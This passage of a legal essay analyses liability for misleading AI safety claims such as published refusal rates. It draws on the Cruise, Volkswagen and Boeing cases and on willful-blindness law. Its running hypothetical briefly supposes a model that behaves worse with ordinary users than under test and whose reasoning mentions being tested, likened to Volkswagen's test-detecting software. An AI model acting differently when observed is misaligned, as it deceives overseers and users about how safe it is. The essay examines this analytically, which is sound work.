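Kumar's 2025 decision, in a case also known as *Shamoon v. General Motors*, applied the Sixth Circuit's list to safety claims about an AI system. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise told journalists that the car had stopped after the impact, but did not publicly disclose the dragging until 24 October, when California suspended the company's permit.

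GM's shareholders sued GM, Cruise and several executives. Kumar, who had to assume at this stage that their factual allegations were true, let the claims about the crash proceed against Cruise and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt. A law firm's internal investigation had found that Vogt learned of the dragging within hours and insisted that Cruise share nothing without his approval. Attributing his state of mind to Cruise was easy because he both knew about the dragging and controlled the company's statements.

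Kumar relied mainly on evidence of what Vogt himself knew. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, say that she used Cruise's regulatory record as a benchmark for its public account, but the record plays a smaller part in her opinion. Cruise offered the innocent explanation that it had been concentrating on its investigation and on informing regulators, which Kumar found unconvincing partly because Cruise had withheld the full video from some regulators. Even so, a report to a regulator that contradicts a public statement would help investors, and new state laws require AI developers to produce more reports to regulators.

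The investors also challenged earlier claims about the technology, with mixed results:

- **"Fully driverless."** Kumar dismissed most of these claims. Remote staff often helped the cars, but she held that reasonable investors would take the phrase to mean that no safety driver sat inside, which was true.
- **"Level 4."** These claims survived against Cruise. The term comes from a technical standard under which the system must do all the driving within the conditions it is designed for. The investors alleged that remote operators directed the cars 2–4% of the time and that cars often stalled in traffic.
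- **"Safer than a human driver."** Kumar dismissed these claims because the investors gave no figures for human drivers to compare with Cruise's.

A refusal rate is more like "Level 4" than "fully driverless", because an outsider can check it against a definition and a test.

None of these claims failed as puffery, the legal term for praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. A better example of puffery is the Northern District of California's *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (2025), a suit over the AI features in GitLab's tools for programmers. In *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026), Pao, Waxman and Piroli attribute the dismissal partly to GitLab's habit of writing "we believe" and "we feel". A developer could probably defend "safety is at the heart of our work" as puffery, but not a stated refusal rate of 97%.

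Vogt and Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote operators intervened. Both were high managerial agents, so Kumar attributed their scienter on the "Level 4" claims to Cruise. GM's finance chief had also told investors "We're full Level 4", and its chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly updates. But the investors had no specific facts showing that any of the GM executives they sued knew about the interventions or the failed stops, so Kumar did not attribute scienter to GM.

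The investors had based their allegation of GM's scienter only on the state of mind of its own executives, so Kumar did not decide whether Vogt's knowledge could count against GM if he had furnished information for its statements. Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that she dismissed the last claims against GM in February 2026 because other people had made the surviving statements. Law360's case timeline, *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*, shows that by June the investors were asking to proceed as a class.

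### When negligence or a false document is enough

Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 also prohibits fraud in the offer or sale of securities. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that two of the section's three parts require no scienter, so negligence is enough. Section 17(a)(2) covers obtaining money or property through a materially misleading statement, and section 17(a)(3) covers business practices that operate as a fraud on buyers. Most courts do not let private investors sue under section 17(a), so enforcement depends on the SEC's willingness to bring a case.

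Section 11 of the same Act is stricter and does let investors sue. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or misleading omission when it takes effect, people who bought shares issued under it can recover losses from the company. The Supreme Court called the company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements" in *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983). Directors and underwriting banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. The company cannot, but it can reduce the damages by proving that the shares fell for other reasons.

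Section 11's main limit is that it covers only the registration statement, including any documents it formally incorporates. A system card on a developer's website is not covered unless the registration statement repeats or incorporates its claims. Omissions about safety can matter, though. Shearman's *Northern District Of California Grants In Part And Denies* describes a suit against the ride-hailing company Lyft over reported sexual assaults by drivers and defective bicycles. Part of the suit survived a motion to dismiss in 2020.

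Opinions receive more protection. In 2015, in a separate Omnicare case, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the registration statement omits important facts about its basis. The added protection gives companies a reason to describe safety in general terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic's registration statement treats alignment problems as mostly prosaic and downplays the danger. That criticism is about emphasis, but buyers would need to identify a specific false statement or misleading omission.

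### If Ben knows everything and says nothing

The table below covers Version 2, where knowledge is split, and a variant of Version 1 in which Ben knows everything. In that variant, Ben has compared the leaked requests with Ana's results and worked out the 70% figure, but he stays silent, and Chloe publishes the 97% figure in good faith.

| Rule | Version 2 | Ben knows and stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
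| Southland | No scienter | Scienter only if Ben helped to produce or approve the statement |
| Omnicare, Sixth Circuit | No scienter | As under Southland, or if Ben is a high managerial agent who tolerates the statement afterwards |
| Dynex and Jackson | No scienter | Probably none unless investors can connect Ben to the statement |
| Tellabs example | Error too small to imply that someone senior knew | Same |
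| Section 17(a)(2) | Liable if the company was negligent and used the figure to sell securities | Same |
| Section 11 | Liable if the registration statement contains the figure | Same |

In Version 2, a Rule 10b-5 claim fails under every approach because the innocent explanation is true. The SEC could still argue that a careful developer would have compared Ben's list with Ana's results before using the figure to sell shares.

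Whether Ben's knowledge counts depends on his connection to the card. If he is a data engineer who never saw a draft, he resembles the three employees in Jackson. If he reviewed the draft and left the sentence in, his knowledge counts under both Southland and Omnicare. Investors would have a harder time than the plaintiff in the Westinghouse case, where the court combined one employee's knowledge with another's innocent act of sending a certificate.

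Under this approach, a company has less to gain than it seems from keeping the people who know about faults away from its system cards. A reviewer like Ben would usually correct the error, and the company would then have made no false statement. Keeping him away on purpose could itself be evidence of recklessness.

Section 11 could apply even in Version 4, where nobody knows that the model behaves worse outside tests. If the registration statement says that the model refuses 97% of harmful requests, that claim is false, and the company's honest belief in it is no defence. If it says only that the model refused 97% in the company's tests, the claim is true, and buyers would have to argue that it was misleading to omit a fact nobody had discovered.

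## Willful blindness: choosing not to find out

The manager in Version 3 never learned that the 97% figure was false, because they cancelled the rerun that would have revealed it. Even under a law that requires knowledge, this ignorance may not protect the manager or the company, because US courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This doctrine, called willful blindness, developed largely in drug cases, where the person who avoids learning the truth is usually the one who commits the crime. It is harder to apply to a company, where one employee may avoid learning the truth and another may publish the statement.

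### An empty space in the trunk

Charles Jewell and a friend were in a bar in Tijuana, Mexico, when a stranger called Ray offered to sell them marijuana. When they declined, he offered them $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend thought it didn't sound right and refused, but Jewell accepted. He looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he saw "a void" that he did not investigate. It was a secret compartment holding 110 pounds of marijuana. After his arrest he told an agent that he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but that he had found nothing and assumed the border officers wouldn't either.

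The charges required Jewell to have acted "knowingly". The trial judge told jurors that they could convict him even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Judge Browning reasoned that people commonly say they "know" things they are not quite certain of, and that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. He added that if deliberate ignorance were a defence, drug traffickers would exploit it.

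Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three colleagues. He gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may decide to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. Kennedy also objected that nobody had told the jurors to acquit Jewell if he actually believed there were no drugs in the car. Kennedy was outvoted, but the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both safeguards.

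### The copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply fryers to an American company, so it bought one of SEB's in Hong Kong and copied everything but the cosmetic features. The fryer it bought carried no US patent markings because SEB had made it for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. He did not find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the design.

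SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing its American customers to infringe the patent, which required proof that Pentalpha knew they were infringing. A lower court had thought it enough that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court disagreed, but held that willful blindness would be enough and that it has two parts:

1. The defendant must personally believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
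2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

Pentalpha lost under this test too. Its chief executive, John Sham, held many US patents and knew that products made for other countries usually lack US patent markings. The Court saw no reason for him to hide the copying from the lawyer except to create "plausible deniability".

Kennedy dissented again, this time alone. He argued that judges should not replace the mental state Congress requires with another they consider equally bad. He also doubted that the two are always equally bad, suggesting that it might depend on why a person stays ignorant. He thought the Court didn't need the doctrine anyway, because jurors could treat Sham's evasions as evidence that he actually knew. This argument works well for Sham, who could have been nearly certain that such an innovative product had a patent. It works less well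 for the manager in Version 3, because nobody had yet counted the leaked requests.

The two-part test also leaves some doubt about what counts as an action. Sham withheld information from a lawyer, but Jewell only left a compartment unopened. The Supreme Court criticised the lower court's test for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid the truth, yet it cited Jewell's case with approval. In *Patently Unusual*, O'Toole (2011) considered this requirement the most important part of the decision and expected the Court to have to explain it further. He writes as a defence lawyer for companies and executives, but he is right that the Court gave few examples.

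### One faulty grader, three mental states

In a refusal test, a second model often grades the answers. Suppose this grader wrongly marks many harmful answers as refusals, so the measured refusal rate is too high.

- **Willful blindness.** The head of the test has read enough answers to believe that the rate is very probably wrong. A colleague has graded a sample by hand, and she tells him not to send her the results.
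- **Recklessness.** She thinks there is perhaps one chance in five that the grader is making serious errors. She has time to check, but publishes the rate without doing so.
- **Negligence.** It never occurs to her that the grader might be wrong, though a careful tester would have checked it.

A willfully blind person is more confident that something is wrong than recklessness requires, and also acts to avoid finding out.

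Willful blindness matters most when a law requires knowledge. If a law covers recklessness, as most courts say Rule 10b-5 does, investors don't have to prove that anyone avoided learning the truth. Jurors may confuse willful blindness with recklessness. O'Toole found no standard instruction that told jurors recklessness was not enough, and the Ninth Circuit's current instruction still rules out only a defendant who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

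Prosecutors have used the doctrine well beyond drug cases. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Yi* (2013) describes the conviction of a chief executive whose company had bought a housing complex with asbestos in some ceilings. The case of David Geisen, who submitted nuclear safety information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a closer parallel to a system card. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2010) defended an instruction that let jurors consider whether he had been deliberately ignorant. The brief relied on evidence that he knew the information very likely contained false statements or concealed important facts.

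### What the pharmacies actually believed

Both parts of the test depend on what the defendant actually thought. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously took the same approach to the False Claims Act, the law at issue in the Westinghouse case.

The public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid often limit what they pay for a drug to the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. Whistleblowers alleged that SuperValu and Safeway offered customers discounts for years but reported their higher retail prices to the government. They also had evidence that the companies believed they should have reported the discounted prices and tried to hide those prices from regulators. An appeals court ruled for the companies anyway. It held that they could not have acted knowingly if a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail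 price, even if the companies had never read it that way.

The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning because liability under the Act depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, not on what someone else might have believed or what its lawyers thought of later. Suppose an AI developer sells its model to a federal agency by stating, "The model refuses 97% of harmful biology requests." If its staff understood the sentence as a prediction about ordinary users and thought it was false, its lawyers could not protect it by arguing later that a reasonable person could take the sentence to mean only the requests in the test. The same rule protects Chloe if she honestly believed the figure, even if a more careful writer would have doubted it.

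The Act's version of deliberate ignorance is also easier to prove than Global-Tech's. According to the Court, it covers people who are aware of a *substantial* risk that their statements are false and intentionally avoid checking, even if the risk isn't a high probability. The Act also covers reckless disregard, whether or not anyone avoided the truth. But the Court gave little guidance on how to prove this kind of recklessness, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court Again Tightens FCA Intent, But Tricky Questions Linger* points out.

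### How an organisation avoids finding out

Under respondeat superior, a company is willfully blind only if at least one employee both holds the belief and avoids confirming it. If one manager suspects a leak and another, who has heard nothing about it, cancels the rerun to save money, neither is willfully blind.

A cancelled rerun fits the second part of the test best, because cancelling is a deliberate act, usually traceable to a person and a date. The reason for cancelling is the difficult part. In *United States of America v. Carmen Denise Heredia* (2007), the Ninth Circuit considered innocent reasons for not looking. Heredia was driving her aunt's car with 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She said she became suspicious only after passing the last exit before a checkpoint, and that it was then too dangerous to pull over. The court held that a decision forced by coercion, an emergency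 or the lack of any real choice is not deliberate avoidance. But it did not require prosecutors to prove that the defendant avoided the truth in order to have a defence later. One judge objected that without this requirement the doctrine could catch innocent people, and the court counted three other federal appeals courts that had adopted the requirement.

A release deadline is a much weaker excuse than a dangerous road, since the company set the deadline and could publish the card without the figure. If the manager would have let the rerun go ahead had they been sure of a good result, they cancelled it because of what it might reveal. If they would have cancelled it anyway, because the company urgently needed the computers for something else, they were not trying to avoid the result.

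A rule that staff report bad findings only orally is a poor example of willful blindness, because people who hear about a problem know about it. The rule mostly removes evidence that they knew. A court might still infer from the rule and other facts that someone was trying to avoid the truth, since the Court of International Trade has noted that circumstantial evidence is enough. A developer may also have a good reason for the rule, because a written account of exactly how a model helped with a biological weapon would be dangerous if it leaked.

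Willful blindness probably doesn't cover an executive who keeps testers' doubts from reaching the people who write system cards. The doctrine requires people to avoid learning something themselves, and this executive kept other people ignorant. Diamantis argues that doing so is morally equivalent to knowledge if the executive's purpose was to limit the company's criminal liability. If the executive knows about a particular fault, they have actual knowledge and the doctrine is unnecessary. The gap in the doctrine is largest when the executive has no particular fault in mind and only wants to keep doubts in general away from the writers. The executive may not even need to give an order because, as Diamantis notes, experienced middle managers learn what their superiors would prefer not to hear.

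Separating the teams can also make tests more reliable. If the people who assemble the training data never see the test requests, they are less likely to include those requests by accident. Diamantis describes other explanations for a missing channel of communication, including a technical fault nobody could have known about and a judgment that the channel would cost too much. A court would have to find out why the company separated the teams before blaming anyone for it.

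Willful blindness is usually hardest to establish when a developer decided never to run a test. The Ninth Circuit considered a company that had disposed of electrical equipment containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. According to ELR's *United States v. Pacific Hide & Fur Depot, Inc* (1985), a summary by an environmental law publisher, the court held that jurors should not have received a willful blindness instruction because the government had too little evidence that the defendants had avoided learning whether the PCB levels were illegal. A developer could run thousands of possible tests, and skipping one out of ignorance or to save money is not deliberate avoidance. The case for willful blindness is much stronger if a specialist has just warned the head of safety that the model would almost certainly fail the test.

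### When it is cheaper not to test

A company that is liable only for what it knows has a reason to learn less. Suppose rerunning a safety evaluation would cost $100,000 and have a 20% chance of revealing a serious leak, which would delay the release at a cost of $10 million. The expected cost of the rerun is then $2.1 million ($100,000 plus 20% of $10 million). Suppose also that outsiders would have a 50% chance of discovering a leak if the company skipped the rerun. The overall chance of exposure is then 10%, so the rerun saves the company money only if exposure would cost it more than $21 million. Legal liability could raise the cost of exposure above that level, but not if the law requires knowledge and nobody at the company knew about the leak.

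Willful blindness would not change this calculation, because a 20% chance of a leak is not a high probability. The doctrine could also give a company a reason to avoid forming suspicions. A cautious lawyer might advise against letting Ben search the training data, because anything he found could turn a later decision not to investigate into willful blindness.

Lawmakers could require developers to run safety tests. Failing to run a required test would then be a violation in itself, and prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone believed. Some AI laws now require developers to assess and report certain risks. But lawmakers can require tests only for dangers they have thought of, and a company may choose the easiest test that satisfies the rule.

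Prosecutors and judges can also make testing less risky by reducing penalties for companies that find and report their own problems, but the reduction has to be large enough. Diamantis cites the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who argued in 2012 that the federal sentencing guidelines did not reduce penalties enough. A company that investigates itself makes the government more likely to discover a violation, and a modest reduction may not make up for that.

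A third approach is to treat a company as knowing what it arranged not to find out. Diamantis's own test would do this for information that was cheap to process and obvious to similar companies, without requiring proof that any one employee was willfully blind. Courts would have to apply it carefully, because a rule that treated the company as knowing everything its staff knew would push companies to spend far too much on collecting information. Diamantis quotes a court that thought such a rule "would likely paralyze a corporation". For well-known faults such as leaked test requests, a duty to test is the simpler remedy, because everyone would know in advance what the company had to do.

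### Changing the facts of Version 3

Suppose that a law makes it an offence to knowingly publish a misleading safety figure, and that the manager in Version 3, who cancelled the rerun after hearing from Ben, also approves the system card.

The cancellation satisfies the second part of the test. Whether the manager's belief satisfies the first depends on how likely they thought the leak was. The Supreme Court gave no percentage, but wrote that one can almost say a willfully blind person actually knew the facts. A manager who was 90% sure would probably qualify, while one who thought the chances were slightly better than even might not. If the manager qualifies, the law treats them as knowing that the figure is misleading, and the company is liable under respondeat superior because the manager was doing their job and trying to help the company.

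Each row below changes only one fact. The manager is 90% sure of a serious leak unless the row gives a different belief.

| Changed fact | Is the company liable for knowing publication? |
| --- | --- |
| The manager is thinking only of the release date and not of any future prosecution. | Yes in the Ninth Circuit. Perhaps not in courts that require a motive to avoid prosecution. |
| Ana never scheduled a rerun, and the manager chooses not to ask for one. | Unclear. Jewell also did nothing, but Global-Tech requires deliberate action. |
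| The manager plays no part in the card and doesn't expect anyone to publish the figure. | Probably not, because nothing connects the manager to the statement. |
| A security breach forces the company to shut down the computers Ana needs. | Probably not, because the manager did not choose to avoid the result. |
| The manager thinks a serious leak is possible but unlikely. | No, because the manager does not believe it is highly probable. |
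| The manager misunderstands Ben and honestly believes that the leak is trivial. | No, even if the belief is foolish. |

If the law also covered recklessness, the company could still be liable in several of these cases. After the security breach, for example, the manager would be approving a figure they thought was probably misleading. The breach explains why nobody checked the figure, but not why the manager let Chloe publish it without a warning. A manager who honestly believed the leak was trivial would not be reckless, though they might be negligent.

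The manager could also avoid liability by telling Chloe the truth, even after cancelling the rerun for the worst of reasons. If the card disclosed that many of the test requests had probably leaked and that the company had cancelled the check, readers would have little reason to rely on the 97%.

### Why Versions 2 and 4 are different

Nobody in Version 2 deliberately avoided learning anything. Ben knows about the leak but not the figure, and Ana and Chloe have no reason to suspect a leak. A prosecutor could not combine Ben's knowledge of the leak with Chloe's failure to ask about it, because she was not trying to stay ignorant. The employees in the Bank of New England case, by contrast, suspected their customer and failed to ask. In the Science Applications case, the D.C. Circuit preferred not to pool employees' knowledge and to rely instead on deliberate ignorance, which requires evidence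 that someone chose not to know.

In Version 4, nobody suspects that the model behaves worse with ordinary users than under test. The staff may have read research showing that some models do this, but that does not mean they believe their own model very probably does. The case would change if Ana noticed that the model's written reasoning often mentioned being tested, and warned the manager that its test behaviour was probably unrepresentative. If the manager believed her and then stopped her from comparing the test results with users' conversations, the manager could be willfully blind.

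## Volkswagen and Boeing: how blame was assigned

Volkswagen and Boeing each admitted conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading a regulator about a product. In both cases prosecutors relied on respondeat superior, under which a company is liable for its employees' crimes, so they never had to combine what innocent employees knew to prove the company's guilt. At Volkswagen the guilty employees included managers in charge of thousands of people. The charge against Boeing rested on the conduct of two pilots, and a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. Both companies also faced claims that required less proof of intent, some of which could have succeeded even if every employee had been honest.

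### A car that recognised its test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's lungs. Before selling a new model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). To get one, it must submit the results of a standard laboratory test. In the test, a driver follows the regulators' published schedule of speeds while the car's wheels turn on rollers, called a dynamometer.

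Publishing the schedule makes the test repeatable, but it also lets software recognise the test. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in January 2017, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had designed such software. A car that detected the standard schedule ran in a "dyno mode" that met the NOx limit. On the road it used a mode that weakened the emission controls, and sometimes emitted about 35 times the permitted amount.

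Around 2012, some customers' cars developed hardware failures. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which put too much stress on their exhaust systems. They refined the cheating software so that cars started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that wasn't being turned. Volkswagen put the new function in new cars and added it to older ones during maintenance, telling regulators and customers only that the update would improve the vehicles.

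Independent researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. Two, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. California's air regulator, working with the EPA, then spent more than a year asking increasingly specific questions and running its own tests. The regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulators that some cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. The company admitted to a defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA made the violation public on 18 September.

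### Who designed the software, approved it and hid it

Some Volkswagen employees intended the deception. In its plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that six supervisors, identified by the letters A to F, knew the cars failed the American emissions limits, knew that software was hiding this from the regulators, and helped to conceal it.

In 2006 Supervisors B, C and F were overseeing a new engine for the American market. They realised they could not design a diesel that met the coming NOx limit and still attracted enough buyers. Engineers working for them borrowed the idea of two modes from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May of that year, one engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating, meaning its purpose was to cheat the test. The engineer added that in this form it could "absolutely not be used" for the American project.

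That autumn, junior engineers, backed by their own supervisors, objected to the software and took the matter to Supervisor B, who ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in November, Supervisor B decided to keep the software and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. Supervisor C took over the department the next year and, after another argument, let the project continue, knowing that the cars could not pass the test honestly.

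More senior people learned of the software when the hardware began to fail. In July 2012 engineers explained the problem to Supervisors A and E, using a document that showed how the software worked. Both supervisors told them to destroy the document. Supervisor A approved the steering-wheel function in April 2013, and a few months later he took charge of a group of about 10,000 employees. After the road study, he and others decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate with the regulators, and staff blamed the high readings on driving patterns and technical issues. The employee who finally revealed the difference departed from a script that Supervisors A and D had approved the day before.

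Before Volkswagen ordered its staff to preserve documents, an in-house lawyer told engineers that the order was coming and that they should check what they had. Several of them took this as a hint to destroy evidence. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, although the company later recovered many of them.

The Volkswagen case is Version 1 of the running example, with at least six people in Chloe's position. Volkswagen's internal communication worked quite well, since the engineers who saw the problem reported it to people who could have stopped it.

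### Three felonies and a $2.8 billion fine

Prosecutors charged Volkswagen with conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods through false statements. The conspiracy count covered defrauding the United States, wire fraud and violating the Clean Air Act. Volkswagen's general counsel, Manfred Doess, told the judge in March 2017 that the company was pleading guilty "because it is guilty on all three counts" (Fortune, 2017). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* breaks the total into a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion.

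The sentencing guidelines would have allowed a far larger fine. Prosecutors started from a loss of $8.5 billion, which they had already halved to allow for the risk of a contested hearing. They multiplied it by two, the minimum for a company as culpable as Volkswagen, to reach $17.1 billion. Then they took off a little under 20% for cooperation and another $11 billion for what Volkswagen had agreed to pay car owners and an environmental fund.

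The multiplier came from Volkswagen's culpability score, which was 11. Volkswagen received five of those points because the unit responsible had at least 5,000 employees and someone among its "high-level personnel" had taken part in the offence, condoned it or been willfully ignorant of it. Volkswagen also accepted that its employees had acted within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, which met the remaining elements of respondeat superior.

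Two employees went to prison in the United States after pleading guilty. A judge sentenced James Liang, an engineer who worked on the software, to 40 months in August 2017, and Oliver Schmidt, a former head of Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years that December. Schmidt was one of six executives and employees whom prosecutors had indicted in January 2017. Good Morning America reported that the Justice Department believed all six lived in Germany, and that Schmidt was arrested during a trip to the United States. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so American authorities could not arrest the others while they stayed there.

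### How high the knowledge went

In the plea agreement, "supervisors" means senior employees below the Management Board, the small group of executives who run a German company. Volkswagen's admission therefore neither accuses nor clears any board member, which leaves the most disputed question open.

German prosecutors have spent more than a decade pursuing individuals. In May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud after a trial of almost four years. Two received prison sentences, the longer of four and a half years, and two received suspended sentences. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that appeals are pending, so these verdicts are not final. A fifth trial, probably the last large one, opened on 24 November 2026. Prosecutors accuse its six defendants of knowing about the software and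 failing to stop the company from making and selling the cars. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028.

No court has reached a verdict on Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive from 2007 to 2015. American prosecutors indicted him in 2018, alleging that staff had told him of the cheating in May 2014 and July 2015 and that he had agreed to continue it. The German charges are fraud, market manipulation and false testimony to a parliamentary committee, according to TimesLIVE's *Dieselgate trial of former VW chief suspended due to ailing health* (2024). His trial in Braunschweig began in September 2024, and he denied all criminal responsibility in court. After a few days of hearings, he had an accident. In July 2025 the court provisionally terminated the proceedings because he was unfit to stand trial, according to The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of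 former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025). By November 2026 it was still unclear whether they would resume, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*.

Knowledge at this level is hard to prove. Volkswagen said in 2016 that staff had put a memo about the road study in Winterkorn's weekend mail in May 2014, and that no record showed whether he had read it. If he read it, he knew that the cars polluted far more on the road, though not necessarily why. If he guessed the reason and avoided asking, an American court might call him willfully blind. If he never read the memo, he was at most careless.

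A Munich court convicted one former member of Volkswagen's Management Board. Rupert Stadler, who had run Audi, received a suspended sentence in 2023 for letting sales continue after the scandal broke. In his confession, Stadler said he had not known that the cars contained illegal software but had recognised the possibility and accepted it. German law treats this as a form of intent. The standard is lower than the American test for willful blindness, which requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable, and it allowed the court to convict Stadler without proof that anyone had told him about the software.

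Volkswagen itself pursued Winterkorn for carelessness. It concluded that from 27 July 2015 he had failed to find out promptly why the cars contained illegal software, and in 2021 he agreed to pay the company €11.2 million. Germany's highest civil court later put the deal in doubt. According to Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025), the shareholders' approval may be void because Volkswagen had not let them ask about Winterkorn's and Stadler's assets.

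### What two pilots left out

Boeing designed the 737 MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to make the nose rise in some manoeuvres. Engineers added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. In Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly soon after take-off. The pilots could not keep control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

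Boeing first planned for MCAS to work only in high-speed turns that airline pilots hardly ever fly. Its engineers later extended the system to much lower speeds, including those just after take-off. The extension mattered to a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) unit called the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training pilots of earlier 737s would need. Boeing wanted the group to accept a short computer course. The company estimated that training in a full flight simulator would cost $243.6 million.

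Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, was the company's main contact with the group. The group had agreed to leave MCAS out of its report on training because it believed the system operated only in rare conditions. In November 2016 Forkner noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator and told a fellow technical pilot in a text chat that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

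The word "unknowingly" means Forkner was not lying before that day, so his later conduct matters more. He did not tell the group about the change. In January 2017 he emailed the group a reminder to delete MCAS from the draft because the system operated "way outside the normal operating envelope". In a statement reproduced by The Gate, the Justice Department said the two pilots had "concealed this information". The group's July 2017 report did not mention MCAS, and neither did the manuals for American airlines' pilots.

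The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) records that other Boeing employees disclosed the wider use of MCAS to different FAA staff, who were responsible for deciding whether the aircraft was airworthy. Collective knowledge would therefore be an awkward theory for a prosecutor, because it would imply that the FAA also knew about the change and that Boeing could hardly have deceived it. The prosecutors avoided this problem by charging Boeing with obstructing the work of the Aircraft Evaluation Group in particular.

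### A guilty company and an acquitted pilot

Under the 2021 agreement, prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States and promised to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million was a penalty, equal to what Boeing had expected to save on simulators. Another $1.77 billion was to go to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Michigan Public (2021) noted that the deal protected the company from further prosecution but not its employees.

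A conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so the charge required the second pilot as well as Forkner, but no one more senior. Prosecutors said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, which they gave as one reason for not appointing an outside monitor. Boeing's culpability score was 5, less than half of Volkswagen's.

The victims' relatives thought this account was far too narrow. Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the Ethiopian crash, and others submitted a *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) to the court, adding their own evidence to the 55 facts Boeing and the prosecutors had agreed on.

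Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. They accused him of defrauding Boeing's airline customers, a different offence from the one Boeing had admitted. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change, that his message was about a malfunctioning simulator, and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of all four remaining counts after deliberating for less than two hours.

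Boeing's admission stood despite Forkner's acquittal. His jury decided only whether the evidence against him left a reasonable doubt, and the 2021 agreement barred Boeing from disputing the agreed facts in a later prosecution on the same charge. In the Portland hotel case, too, a manager's acquittal had made no difference to the company's liability. But the acquittal of the central figure weakens the Boeing case as evidence that respondeat superior works. No jury heard the case against the company, and a large manufacturer that depends on government contracts may have good reasons to admit a crime that prosecutors would have struggled to prove.

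### From a rejected plea to a dismissal

In May 2024 the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. In July Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the original charge. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December. He objected to a provision on diversity in choosing an outside monitor and to the small role the plea agreement gave the court.

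The two sides then negotiated a settlement with no conviction. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), signed on 29 May, Boeing again admitted that its conduct violated the conspiracy law. News reports usually put the agreement's value at $1.1 billion. Of this, $243.6 million was a further penalty, which brought Boeing's total fine to the legal maximum, and $444.5 million was for the families. Boeing had to spend the remaining $455 million on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes.

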